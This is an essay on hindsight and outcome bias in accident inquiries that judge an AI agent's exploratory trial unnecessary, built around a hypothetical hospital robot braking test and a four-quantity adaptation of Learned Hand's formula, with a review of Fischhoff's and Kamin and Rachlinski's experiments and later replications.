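# Hindsight bias in judging, after an accident, that an AI agent's real-world exploration was unnecessary

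## What a ruling of "unnecessary" claims

An AI agent is a software system, sometimes with a robot's body, that chooses and carries out actions instead of only answering questions. *Real-world exploration*, or a *trial* for short, is any action an agent takes in the real world at least partly to learn something it does not yet know. Trials can hurt people, and a branch of AI safety research deals with that problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration as minimising the undesirable behaviour or harm that arises while an algorithm learns. When a trial hurts someone, investigators have to judge afterwards whether the agent should have run it. They may rule that it was unnecessary, because the agent could have learned the same thing more safely. They already know how the trial ended when they make that ruling, and psychologists and legal scholars have argued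 for decades that such knowledge distorts judgment.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a robot to deliver linen and medicines. Contractors have just coated a ramp on its route, and the robot has no data on its stopping distance there. It drives down the ramp and brakes to measure the distance, but slides and injures a porter. The inquiry finds that the robot could have simulated the ramp, searched the fleet's logs or asked the facilities manager, and rules the braking test unnecessary.

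The simulator, the logs and the manager are *alternative sources*, meaning any simulator, existing data or human adviser that the agent could have used before or instead of the trial. Logs of earlier runs are also *offline data*, meaning records collected before the decision. *Decision time* is when the robot committed itself to the test. Judging the test *ex ante* means relying on what people or machines could have known at decision time, while judging it *ex post* means judging with knowledge of what followed. Courts face the same problem in negligence cases, where they decide whether somebody took reasonable care. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) explains that judges and jurors must estimate after an accident how probable it was before.

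### Three claims in one word

An investigator who writes "unnecessary" may mean that the robot did not need to know its stopping distance on the ramp. Perhaps it could have taken the lift, or gone down the ramp so slowly that the distance hardly mattered. This is a claim about the value of learning the stopping distance by any method, so it implies that simulating it was unnecessary too.

The investigator may instead accept that the robot needed the stopping distance but claim that another source would have supplied it, such as the simulator or existing logs from a similar ramp.

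The claim that another source would have exposed the danger is separate from the claim that it would have supplied the missing figure. The facilities manager almost certainly could not have given a stopping distance, but she might well have mentioned that the coating stays slick for two days, or that porters come round the corner at the bottom with trolleys. The logs could have contained an accurate stopping distance for the dry coating but no record that the ramp was damp that afternoon. Either kind of information would have helped the porter only if it led someone to call off the test or change it.

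Claims of this kind appear in print, usually in a single sentence. *Trial without Error* (2017), a paper about having humans block a learning system's dangerous actions, makes one about AI systems that had behaved badly without physically endangering anyone. It claims that the bad outcomes could have been avoided if human operators had monitored the systems in real time. That may well be true, but the sentence doesn't include how likely the operators were to catch the problem or what the monitoring would have cost. Both numbers would be useful because the same paper documents serious difficulties in scaling up human intervention.

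Negligence law treats these questions separately. Guttel (2007), in *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions*, quotes the legal scholar Bruce Chapman, who says an injured person must show that some precaution would have prevented the injury and, separately, that it was reasonable to require that precaution. An inquiry that proves the facilities manager would have mentioned the slick coating if asked has met only the first requirement. It must still show that the robot, or somebody, ought to have asked her.

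### Whose decision, and whether the rules allowed it

The "somebody" being judged could be the robot, the company that developed it or the hospital that operates it. An inquiry can sensibly assess the quality of the robot's choice by checking whether its planning made good use of the information it had, but legal duty is a separate question. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an AI agent cannot owe a legal duty, so the law must assign the duty elsewhere, for instance to the deployer.

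Other writers focus on the developer. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard", under which a system is judged by whether its interface and architecture enforce the norms of real cooperation with its users. The proposal would also require whichever company controls the logging to preserve tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls and approvals, which would be very useful in an inquiry into the ramp. *Operational Agency* (2026) compares a developer who ignores discoverable signs of risk with a tugboat operator who failed to acquire the means of knowing about a danger, and concludes that the developer's position is arguably harder to defend. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports the suggestion that developers may be liable for defective design, but notes that no established legal doctrine yet covers the failures of autonomous agents.

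Whether the test was unnecessary depends on which party is being judged, because the parties knew different things and could reach different sources. The robot may have had no way to ask the facilities manager, but the hospital employs her and could have asked. A developer can build a model of floor friction once and spread the cost over every robot it sells. The test could therefore be a reasonable choice by the robot even if the hospital was at fault for not informing it. The crash of an Uber self-driving car is a somewhat similar case. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* reports that the company had an oversight function but rarely used it, and that the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident to the company's "inadequate safety culture".

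The question of whether a trial was necessary arises only if the rules permitted it. An exploring system has to try actions that are not the best ones, but *Absolutist AI* (2023) points out that some of these would be so disastrous that nobody wants the system to try them even once. If the hospital forbids braking tests wherever people walk, the robot broke that rule whether or not a simulator was available and whether or not the porter was there. An inquiry that calls such a test unnecessary has identified the wrong fault, and will probably recommend a better simulator when the robot needed a constraint.

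Some critics of cost-benefit reasoning would forbid much more than it does. *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* appeals to the common belief that it is unjust to create substantial, foreseeable risks to other people, which they have not accepted, merely for one's own benefit, even when one's expected gain exceeds their expected loss. The porter never agreed to stand near a braking test. Anyone persuaded by this objection will judge many trials impermissible without asking whether they were necessary. The objection is strongest when the risk is large and the gain is private, and weaker when the deliveries serve patients and the risk is similar to those that people in a busy hospital already impose on one another. If a trial is permissible despite the objection, someone still has to decide how much checking was enough.

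### Learned Hand's formula, adapted

Lawyers have a standard way of putting that last question, which comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York harbour after two men from a tug had readjusted its lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller holed it, and sank. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore the evening before. Judge Learned Hand made the question of whether the owner had taken proper care depend on three quantities: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if B is less than P × L.

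Later judges have had to define P more exactly. In *Mesman v. Crane Pro Services*, a case about a worker gravely injured by a falling load of steel, Posner (2008) reads it as the probability of the accident "that the precaution would have prevented". In his example, the probability is 0.001, the loss is $1 million and the precaution costs $500. The expected loss is $1,000, so failing to spend the $500 is negligent. The qualification about prevention matters because some precautions are more certain to work than others. The load fell because the crane's lifting beam struck an old operator's cab. According to Posner, removing the cab would certainly have prevented the accident, but an adjustable limit switch would have been less certain to do so, since the operator might neglect to adjust it.

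A simulator or an adviser resembles the adjustable switch. It stops nothing by itself. It yields information, and then someone has to act on the information. For that reason it helps to write the chance of success as a separate number. The adaptation that follows is this text's own, and no court has adopted it. It has four quantities, all of them ex ante:

- p is the chance that the trial causes harm.
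- L is the size of that harm.
- r is the chance that the alternative source would have averted harm that was coming.
- c is the cost of using the source.

Consulting the alternative source first was worthwhile if r × p × L, the harm an agent could expect to avoid by doing so, exceeded c. This comparison is the *necessity test*. A source can avert harm by supplying the figure, which makes the trial pointless, or by revealing a danger that leads someone to cancel the trial or clear the ramp. Both count towards r.

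The cost c should include more than the bill for computing time. Perry (2024) criticises the conventional Hand formula for counting only the burden on the person who takes a precaution, and not the harm it does to others. If the robot waits half a day for a simulation and medicines reach the wards late, patients bear part of c.

In the ramp case, suppose that at decision time the test had a 2 percent chance of causing an injury, and that an injury would cost $100,000. The expected harm was then $2,000. Suppose also that a simulation would have cost $1,000 and had a 30 percent chance of averting an injury that would otherwise have happened. Simulating first would have reduced the expected harm by $600, which is less than the simulation's cost, so the robot was not required to simulate first. An investigator who gets one of these numbers wrong can reach the opposite verdict.

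| Estimate | p | r | r × p × L | Simulate first (c = $1,000)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stood at decision time | 0.02 | 0.3 | $600 | No |
| Only r raised | 0.02 | 0.9 | $1,800 | Yes |
| Only p raised | 0.10 | 0.3 | $3,000 | Yes |
| Both raised | 0.10 | 0.9 | $9,000 | Yes |

The errors in the table are large, but smaller ones would also change the verdict. With everything else fixed, it changes once r passes 0.5 or p passes about 3.3 percent, and few investigators could say with confidence that a risk had been 2 percent and not 4. Small errors also multiply. Raising only p to 0.03 gives $900, and raising only r to 0.4 gives $800, so neither error changes the verdict by itself. Together they give $1,200, which is enough to change it.

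The same arithmetic can also show that an excuse is bad. Each alternative source has its own r and its own c, so a hospital that proves simulation was too expensive has not explained why nobody called the facilities manager. If a call would have cost $20 of everybody's time, it was worth making as long as it had a better than 1 percent chance of averting an injury that would otherwise have happened. Simulation may also have been worthwhile for the developer, because a friction model that costs $200,000 to build and serves a thousand such ramps costs $200 per ramp, well under the $600 that each simulation could be expected to save.

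The test assumes that the robot needed to know the stopping distance. Whatever the value of r, the test doesn't show whether that knowledge was worth an expected $2,000 of harm, which is the separate question about the value of learning.

### What r consists of

Of the four numbers, r is the one that investigators are most likely to fill in without noticing. To say that the robot "could have simulated the ramp" is to treat r as if it were close to 1. In fact a source averts harm only if four things all go right:

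1. The source was accessible at decision time.
2. Someone put the right question to it.
3. It answered correctly.
4. Someone recognised what the answer meant and heeded it.

If the steps' chances of success are 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, then r is their product, about 0.30. The source would have failed about seven times in ten, even though each step was more likely than not to succeed.

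Access and the choice of question are both problems for human oversight in particular. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) recommends simulated exploration and checking risky actions with a human, but says that checking may be impractical because an agent may need to take too many exploratory actions, or take them too fast, for people to judge. It proposes an agent that can tell which of its exploratory actions are risky and asks people only about those. But an agent with no suspicion of the coating will not ask about it. The robot might have asked the facilities manager whether the ramp was open, and she might truthfully have said yes without mentioning the coating.

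A simulator can also give wrong answers. For example, one that still uses the old surface's friction will give a reassuring but incorrect figure for the new surface.

Hand's barge case best illustrates the heeding step. The tug's men had checked the *Anna C*'s lines themselves, and Hand found "not the slightest ground" for thinking that they would have listened to a protest from the bargee. The Second Circuit therefore did not blame the bargee's absence for the barge's breaking loose. It did blame his absence for the sinking, because he would have examined the damage and called for help, and two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep her afloat. The owner could therefore recover the collision damage in full but had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. In the terms of the necessity test, the missing bargee had an r near zero for the breaking loose and a high r for the sinking.

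Knowing about the accident inflates r at two steps. An investigator testing the simulator afterwards will naturally enter a newly coated, damp ramp, because that is what hurt the porter. The investigator will also read the output as a warning, knowing that there was something to warn of. Setting those two chances to 1 and leaving the others unchanged raises r from 0.30 to 0.63. The product is then $1,260, which implies that the robot should have simulated first, even though the simulator is the same.

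### Every ramp that looked the same

When the robot made its decision, nobody could tell which ramp would lead to an accident. The robot would have followed the same rule on every ramp that looked the same, so an investigator has to apply the necessity test to all of them.

Across a thousand such ramps, braking tests with a 2 percent risk of injury would cause twenty injuries and $2 million of harm. Simulating first every time would cost $1 million and prevent 30 percent of the injuries, or six, saving $600,000. The hospitals would spend $400,000 more than they saved. Someone who looks only at the porter's ramp compares a $1,000 simulation with a $100,000 injury, so simulating first seems the obvious choice.

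The injured worker's lawyer in the crane case asked for almost exactly that comparison. He wanted the jury told that it could find negligence if effective precautions cost less than the damage that might reasonably be expected, even if the particular failure was unlikely. Posner called this a garbled version of Hand's formula because it does not multiply the harm by its probability.

Investigators rarely see the other ramps, because nobody opens an inquiry into the 980 braking tests that hurt no one. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) describe a similar imbalance for radiologists who use AI to read scans. A missed cancer routinely leads to a review, while a correct diagnosis hardly ever does. In their illustrative model, a cancer missed because of the AI has an 80 percent chance of being recognized as such, while a cancer found thanks to the AI has a 1 percent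 chance. These figures are assumptions, not measurements, but the imbalance seems plausible.

It is hard to decide which ramps count as looking the same. If a sign reading "wet coating" stood at the top of the ramp and the robot's camera could read it, then ramps with signs form a separate group with a higher p, and grouping them with ordinary ramps would excuse the robot too easily. But if the ramp is described as damp, freshly coated and busy with porters at the change of shift, p rises with each added detail until the group contains only accidents. A detail belongs in the description only if the party being judged could have known it at the time of the decision. The hospital knew when shifts changed, but the robot may not have, so that detail may not belong in the description used to judge the robot.

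### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Two biases can lead people to judge a reasonable trial unnecessary after an accident. *Hindsight bias* is judging a known outcome to have been more foreseeable than it was. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a manager whose new employee lasts only a year. Senior management looks into the hiring and finds "warning signs" that the manager should have noticed. *Outcome bias* is judging a decision worse because it turned out badly, even when the estimate of its risk stays the same. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated this bias by telling people the probabilities the decision maker had faced, so the outcome gave them no further information about the risk.

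Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, distinguish hindsight bias from outcome bias using the example of a patient who dies after a risky operation. Someone who now thinks the death was foreseeable shows hindsight bias, while someone who rates the surgeon's decision or competence lower because the patient died shows outcome bias.

In the ramp case, an investigator with hindsight bias puts the chance of a slide at 10 percent when it was 2 percent, or feels sure that the facilities manager would have mentioned the coating. The bias distorts p or r, so correct arithmetic gives a false verdict. An investigator with outcome bias may accept all the original figures, agree that $600 is less than $1,000, and still conclude that the robot chose badly, because a man is hurt. Better estimates would not change that conclusion, because this investigator's estimates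 were already right.

The experimental evidence for hindsight bias is less consistent than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one successful and two failed replications of a founding experiment from 1975. Researchers also disagree about how hindsight bias and outcome bias combine. Baron and Hershey describe hindsight bias as one way an outcome affects how people judge a decision, alongside a direct effect, while Blank and colleagues found that the two biases acted independently in their survey about the Olympics. On either view, an inquiry can suffer from both at once.

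Baron and Hershey remark that after a bad outcome, people readily think of the argument that the decision maker should have gathered more information first. That argument is "equally true whether the outcome is good or bad", and a bad outcome only makes it more noticeable. The robot could have simulated the ramp on any of the days when it stopped in time. If the inquiry would not have faulted the robot for failing to do so then, the inquiry needs a reason other than the porter's injury to fault it now. Such a reason may exist, since an accident can reveal facts about what the robot or the hospital knew. But an investigator who never writes down p and r will find it hard to tell whether the injury supplied evidence or only brought the complaint to mind.

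## How knowing the outcome changes what seems foreseeable

An investigator who knows how the braking test ended can't judge its risk again without that knowledge. Psychologists can approximate this by giving groups of people the same case and telling only some of them how it ended, so that any systematic difference between the groups' estimates comes from knowing the ending. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) reported three such experiments and began the modern research on hindsight bias. Fischhoff measured how probable the ending seemed and which facts seemed to matter, and an inquiry into an unused simulator or log depends on both judgments.

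### One war with four endings

Students at two Israeli universities read passages of about 150 words on real events that few of them would recognise. One described a war that the British in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, and their troops suffered in the heat and cold. Other passages described a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy patients.

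Each passage had four possible endings. One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of the endings as true, with a different ending for each group, so three of the four read something false. All the students then estimated the probability of each ending from the information in the passage.

Students who read no ending gave the British a 33.8 percent chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57.2 percent. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave the Gurkhas a 38.4 percent chance, compared with 21.3 percent among those who read no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across his passages. In every one, students who had read an ending rated it as more likely, whether or not it was true, and the average increase was 10.8 percentage points. Only 2.1 percent of the students who had read an ending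 gave it a probability of 100 percent. An investigator who admits that nobody could have been certain of an accident may therefore still be overestimating p.

Fischhoff also found that reading an ending multiplied the odds students gave it by 1.96 on average, and the multiple tended to be larger for endings that had seemed unlikely. In the ramp case, a 2 percent risk of injury means odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying those odds by 1.96 gives 1 to 25, or about 3.8 percent. With r at 0.3 and L at $100,000, the expected saving from simulating first rises from $600 to about $1,150. That exceeds the simulation's cost of $1,000, so an average-sized shift would be enough to change the verdict. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the least likely ending in the experiment started at 6.3 percent and the students were not investigating an injury.

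### Why one line in the log stands out

The students also rated, from one to seven, how relevant each fact in the passage was in determining the outcome. The ratings below come from a run of the Gurkha passage with about sixteen students in each group.

| Fact in the passage | No ending | British victory | Gurkha victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks | 4.28 | 5.78 | 4.11 |
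| It was hard even to find the enemy in the mountains | 4.39 | 5.72 | 3.72 |
| The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men | 6.00 | 4.44 | 5.11 |
| The campaign began ingloriously | 4.50 | 4.61 | 5.89 |

The passage contained twelve facts. Students who read no ending ranked the officers' hard-won caution eleventh, while students who read that the British had won ranked it first. The small size of the Gurkha force ranked first without an ending and near the bottom with the British victory. With groups this small, chance may explain part of the change in any single fact's rank. But in every run of the experiment, Fischhoff found a statistically significant tendency for the ending to change which facts seemed relevant. Some facts gained importance and others lost it, with no general increase.

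Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who noticed the same thing in the warnings before Pearl Harbor. She wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" beforehand.

Suppose the robot fleet's logs run to 40,000 lines, and one line records a robot's wheels slipping for half a second on a freshly coated floor in another building. Before the accident, that line was among thousands of others about flat batteries, blocked doors and a lift that stopped short. An investigator who searches the logs because a robot slid will read it as a warning that somebody missed. Similarly, the simulator may have settings for slope, load, tyre wear, braking force and surface friction. Once the porter is hurt, friction looks like the setting any competent engineer would have changed first. This change in what seems relevant is one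 reason to expect hindsight to inflate r at the steps of asking the right question and heeding the answer.

People can be right to change how relevant they consider a fact after learning the outcome, because the outcome can teach them about causes. The students were rating how far each fact had determined the outcome, and Fischhoff concedes that news of a Gurkha victory might show how much the climate had hurt the British. An investigator who learns that low friction caused the slide has likewise learned something true, but would be wrong to assume that someone who didn't know about the slide would also have singled out friction. Fischhoff tested for that mistake separately.

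### Trying to set the ending aside

In the second experiment, 80 statistics students read the passages with endings and tried to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They mostly failed, rating the ending they had read 9.2 percentage points more likely, on average, than students who had read no ending. That was not significantly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment, where nobody had tried to ignore the ending. The effect was weaker for the Gurkha war, where two of the four endings seemed less likely to students who had read them than to students who had read no ending. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except sampling error.

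The students could not set aside their new sense of which details mattered either. Those trying to ignore a British victory believed they would have seen that the officers' caution was important even without knowing the outcome, while those trying to ignore a Gurkha victory believed they would have seen that it was unimportant. Both groups had read the same passage, so they could not both have been right.

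An investigator has to judge what somebody else could have known, and Fischhoff's third experiment comes closest to that task. He asked 94 students to guess how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Guessers who had read an ending thought the others had given it 8.7 points more, on average, than guessers who had not. Those who had read an ending also expected the others to have noticed patterns of relevance that they saw only in hindsight themselves. Fischhoff concludes that people who know the outcome work out what they would have thought without it and attribute that to the other person. Investigators could easily do this with the facilities manager, or with an engineer who decided not to run the simulator, but it isn't obvious that they would do it with a robot.

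Participants who were told an outcome also gave more reasons for their answers. Fischhoff suggests that knowing what happened may help people decide where to look for reasons and which to accept. If investigators list a dozen reasons why the slide was foreseeable, knowing that it happened may have helped them find those reasons.

His preferred explanation is that as soon as people hear how a case ended, they merge the ending with everything else they know about it, so naturally that they don't notice any change. He also suggests that they may reason backwards from the ending, like someone who solves a maze from the exit and never sees the wrong turnings. An engineer who traces the slide back from the porter to the brake record, and from there to the coating, follows a single path, while someone looking forward from the top of the ramp had to consider many possible problems, most of which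 never occurred.

### Memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs later divided hindsight bias into three levels. *Memory distortion* is misremembering one's own earlier judgment, *inevitability* is the belief that the event had to happen, and *foreseeability* is the belief that one could have seen it coming. They think people who believe they could have foreseen an event also tend to believe it was inevitable, though they admit the evidence for this is sparse.

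Researchers study memory distortion by questioning the same people twice, because people can only misremember a judgment they have already made. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

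An investigator who first hears of the ramp after the accident has no forecast to misremember, but witnesses' distorted memories can still affect the inquiry. A facilities manager who thought that morning that the ramp would be fine may sincerely remember having had doubts. If the investigator believes her, they will raise their estimate of how much a call to her would have revealed, and therefore raise r.

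Roese and Vohs trace memory distortion to two processes. People may fail to retrieve their earlier judgment, and they also update their knowledge, with new information strengthening memories that agree with it. Updating could affect even an investigator who never made a forecast, because it also changes how people remember evidence. Roese and Vohs cite an experiment by Carli in which participants read about a romantic encounter, and some learned that it ended in rape. A week later, those participants misremembered details in ways that fitted the ending. An investigator who reads the robot's logs one week and writes about them the next could make the same kind of error, which is a good reason to reread them.

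The sense that an outcome was inevitable doesn't depend on an earlier forecast. According to Roese and Vohs, it comes mainly from *sensemaking*, the effort to find a causal explanation that gives an event meaning. A better explanation produces a stronger bias. Even a surprising outcome can come to seem inevitable if people find a coherent explanation that resolves the surprise. This is a problem for accident inquiries, because their purpose is to find such an explanation.

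Thinking about what might have happened instead can weaken or strengthen hindsight bias. Merely imagining that the robot stopped in time tends to weaken the bias, because it keeps another outcome in view. Adding a prominent cause that explains the outcome tends to strengthen it. An investigator who calls the braking test unnecessary means something close to "If the robot had simulated the ramp, the porter would not have been hurt," which adds such a cause. Reaching that verdict may therefore make the accident look more predictable than it did when the inquiry began.

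An investigator, too, can believe after an accident that they would have seen it coming. Part of this belief comes from mistaking the ease of explaining an outcome for certainty about it. In several experiments that Roese and Vohs review, people who had to produce two explanations for an outcome showed more hindsight bias than people who had to produce ten, apparently because two are easier to think of. An investigator who quickly thinks of two reasons why the ramp was bound to be slippery might well feel surer that they would have foreseen the accident than one who struggled to find ten.

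Motives also affect hindsight bias, and may do so in opposite directions for different people. Findings conflict on whether bad outcomes increase or decrease the bias. According to Roese and Vohs, one possible explanation is whether the person felt in control. People who felt in control of a failure tend to say they could never have seen it coming, which protects them from blame, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. If that is right, the robot's developers will understate how foreseeable the slide was, which could excuse an avoidable trial, and an outside investigator will overstate it, which could condemn a reasonable one.

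### How large and how reliable the effect is

Fischhoff's groups often had about twenty students each, but a larger study also found the effect. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, using 890 participants, and found an effect of d = 0.60. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, d = 0.60 means that about 73 percent of people who know the ending rate it as more probable than the average person who doesn't, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

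Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment from *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) on forward-looking judgments about the results of scientific experiments. With 608 participants, they found a smaller effect (d = 0.40).

Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), however, found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who did not. Their paper, *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, reports an experiment with 431 people in Brazil, in which those told the ending were asked to ignore it. They pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis and got d = 0.12. The printed interval runs from 0.07 to 0.37, which is so lopsided around 0.12 that one of the numbers may be a misprint.

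The Brazilian study is better evidence against a large effect in that population than against any effect at all. If the researchers divided their participants evenly among five groups, as Fischhoff did in his first experiment, each group had about 86 people. A single comparison between two groups of that size would detect an effect of 0.60 about 97% of the time, but an effect of 0.39 only about 70% of the time and an effect of 0.2 only about 25% of the time.

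The second failed replication in FORRT's atlas, Pinto (2024), may not be separate from the Brazilian one. Both studies combined a replication of Fischhoff with an investigation of depressive symptoms, and their null results are worded almost identically. The atlas doesn't establish whether they used the same participants. Until that is known, it is safer to count one failed replication and a possible second than to conclude that failures outnumber successes two to one.

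Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give steadier estimates than single studies. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more probable, which converts to a d of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. If judgments follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that about 65 percent of people who know an outcome score above the average of those who do not.

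Researchers describe this number very differently. Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, in *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, cite 0.39 and call the effect "large and pervasive". Christensen-Szalanski and Willham call their similar figure small and suggest that the bias may be less worrying than researchers commonly assume. They estimate that it would change the decisions of between 0 and 27 percent of people, depending on the outcome and how familiar the task is. The bias matters more in practice when the case was close to begin with. Doubling p reverses the verdict in the ramp case, but not in a case where a $20 phone call would have saved an expected $1,000.

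The narrow interval around 0.39 describes the average effect, but the size of the effect varies. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories, and larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. An accident is a real event with a bad outcome, so the bias in an inquiry could be smaller than average. But accidents are usually improbable, and Fischhoff found that improbable endings shifted people's estimated odds the most. Applying a single correction to every investigator's estimate would therefore be rash.

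Experience may not protect investigators either. Roese and Vohs report that the 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to less hindsight bias, while the 2004 one, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real settings. The weight of the evidence supports that conclusion, though the size of the effect in any particular inquiry is uncertain.

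### Estimates of p, not of r

Almost all of this research is about p, the probability of an outcome. An investigator must also estimate r before ruling that the robot should have used the simulator first, but none of these studies measures how hindsight affects that estimate.

The closest evidence comes from experiments, described in Blank, Musch and Pohl's *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise After the Event* (2007), in which people watched a blurred image become clear. Once they knew what the image showed, they thought they had been able to recognise it much earlier than they or other people really had. Other researchers found that people similarly misjudged when the solution to an anagram or puzzle had become obvious. Roese and Vohs give a medical example, in which a physician who has seen a tumour on a recent X-ray testifies that a colleague should have spotted it on an older one that looks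 fine to the unaided eye. An engineer could misjudge old simulator output in the same way.

Bradfield and Wells (2005), whose study Roese and Vohs also describe, tested something close to whether a source of information seems more adequate once people know the outcome. Participants watched a video about a couple and predicted which partner had been unfaithful. Those who then learned that their prediction was correct were more likely to say that the video had supported it well.

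But all these people had seen the image, the puzzle or the video. Someone judging an unused simulator must also guess what anyone would have tested in it and how they would have used the results. Hindsight probably distorts those guesses too, since it affects judgments of relevance, but this is an inference. The rise in r from 0.30 to 0.63 in the ramp example illustrates how the distortion could work, but no experiment supports the size of that rise.

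Researchers could test this by giving two groups the ramp file as it stood before the braking test, telling only one group about the porter, and asking both how likely it was that a simulation would have led engineers to call off the test. Engineers who had not heard about the accident could then set up the simulator themselves and decide whether to go ahead. The share who called off the test would show which group's estimate was closer.

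## How verdicts on untaken precautions change after harm

A higher estimate of the probability of harm matters to an inquiry only if it changes the ruling. Kamin and Rachlinski tested whether it does, using a case that could be decided with Learned Hand's formula. They asked 76 Stanford undergraduates whether a city should pay, or should have paid, for a precaution against flooding. Only some of the students knew that a flood had followed.

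### The drawbridge operator

In the story, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge across a river that usually freezes from December to April. No boats pass in winter, so the bridge doesn't need an operator for traffic then, but ice or debris could catch under it and dam the river. A winter operator could watch the weather and raise the bridge to prevent this, but would cost $100,000 a year. A flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so hiring the operator would make sense if the chance of a preventable flood were above 10 percent a year.

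Twenty-five students heard a recording of a city committee discussing whether to hire a bridge operator. The other 51 heard a recording of a trial held after the city had decided against hiring one. In the trial version, a barge broke loose during the bridge's first winter and lodged under it with large chunks of ice. The river flooded a bakery, and its owner sued. The same actors gave practically the same testimony in both versions. A meteorologist said that the river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. The current dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters. A retired inspector claimed there had been four or five cases in 40 years but couldn't recall a specific one. The judge told the jurors to estimate the probability from the information available when the city made its decision.

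Six of the 25 students on the committee (24 percent) wanted to hire the operator, while 29 of the 51 on the jury (56.9 percent) held the city liable for not hiring one. The jurors also gave higher estimates of the yearly risk. With so few students, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points, but even 11 points would matter to a city in court.

About half of the jurors were warned about hindsight. The judge asked them at the start to consider how events could have turned out differently, and reminded them at the end that hindsight is always 20/20. The city's lawyer asked them to imagine a winter without a flood and an operator sitting uselessly in a booth. Among the warned jurors, 14 of 25 (56.0 percent) found the city liable, compared with 15 of 26 (57.7 percent) of those who weren't warned. A comparison this small could easily fail to detect a drop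 of 20 points, so it doesn't prove that warnings are useless. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the jurors may not have done what the judge asked. In earlier studies that reduced the bias, participants had to state reasons why something else might have happened.

The experiment differs from a real trial in several ways, most of which its authors point out. The jurors were students who decided alone, and the effect of group discussion on the bias was unknown. The judge didn't mention the plaintiff's burden of proof, which may have made the effect larger. A trial also invites people to assign blame, while a committee hearing doesn't, so the setting may explain part of the difference between the trial and hearing results. The last two problems matter less for an accident inquiry, because many inquiries have no plaintiff or formal burden of proof, and people often expect them to look for fault.

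The probability estimates raise a different problem, because they clustered around the 10 percent threshold. Fourteen students answered 5 percent and eleven answered 15 percent. Among those who thought the city should have an operator, the average estimate was similar on the committee (15.85 percent) and the jury (17.78 percent). The averages were also similar among those who thought it should not have one (7.03 and 6.53 percent). Some students may have reached a verdict first and then picked a number to match. Kamin and Rachlinski think the threshold distorted the numbers but not the verdicts. Either way, an investigator's written estimate of p is weaker evidence than it appears if the investigator already knew which values would lead to a verdict against the trial. In the ramp case the verdict changes at about 3.3 percent, so an investigator who reports a 5 percent risk may have started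 from the verdict.

### Perhaps the committee was wrong

The difference between 24 and 57 percent shows that the two groups disagreed, but not which group was closer to the truth. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that people may underestimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, which they call a "foresight bias". Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, noted that researchers had not tested which estimates were more accurate.

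The testimony about the river doesn't settle whether the committee's majority was right. The water was dangerously high in five of 60 years. If a flood needed water that high, this would suggest a yearly risk of at most about 8 percent, and the majority was right. But five is a small count, and the river had no bridge during those 60 years. Ice and debris caught on the new bridge might have dammed the river in other years too.

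Hindsight can't be more accurate in every case. Fischhoff's students raised their estimates of whichever ending they had read. Since only one of the four endings could happen, and the raised estimates add up to more than 100 percent, some of them must have been too high. This doesn't show that the committee was right, though, because people might still underestimate rare accidents in particular, and an accident might correct them.

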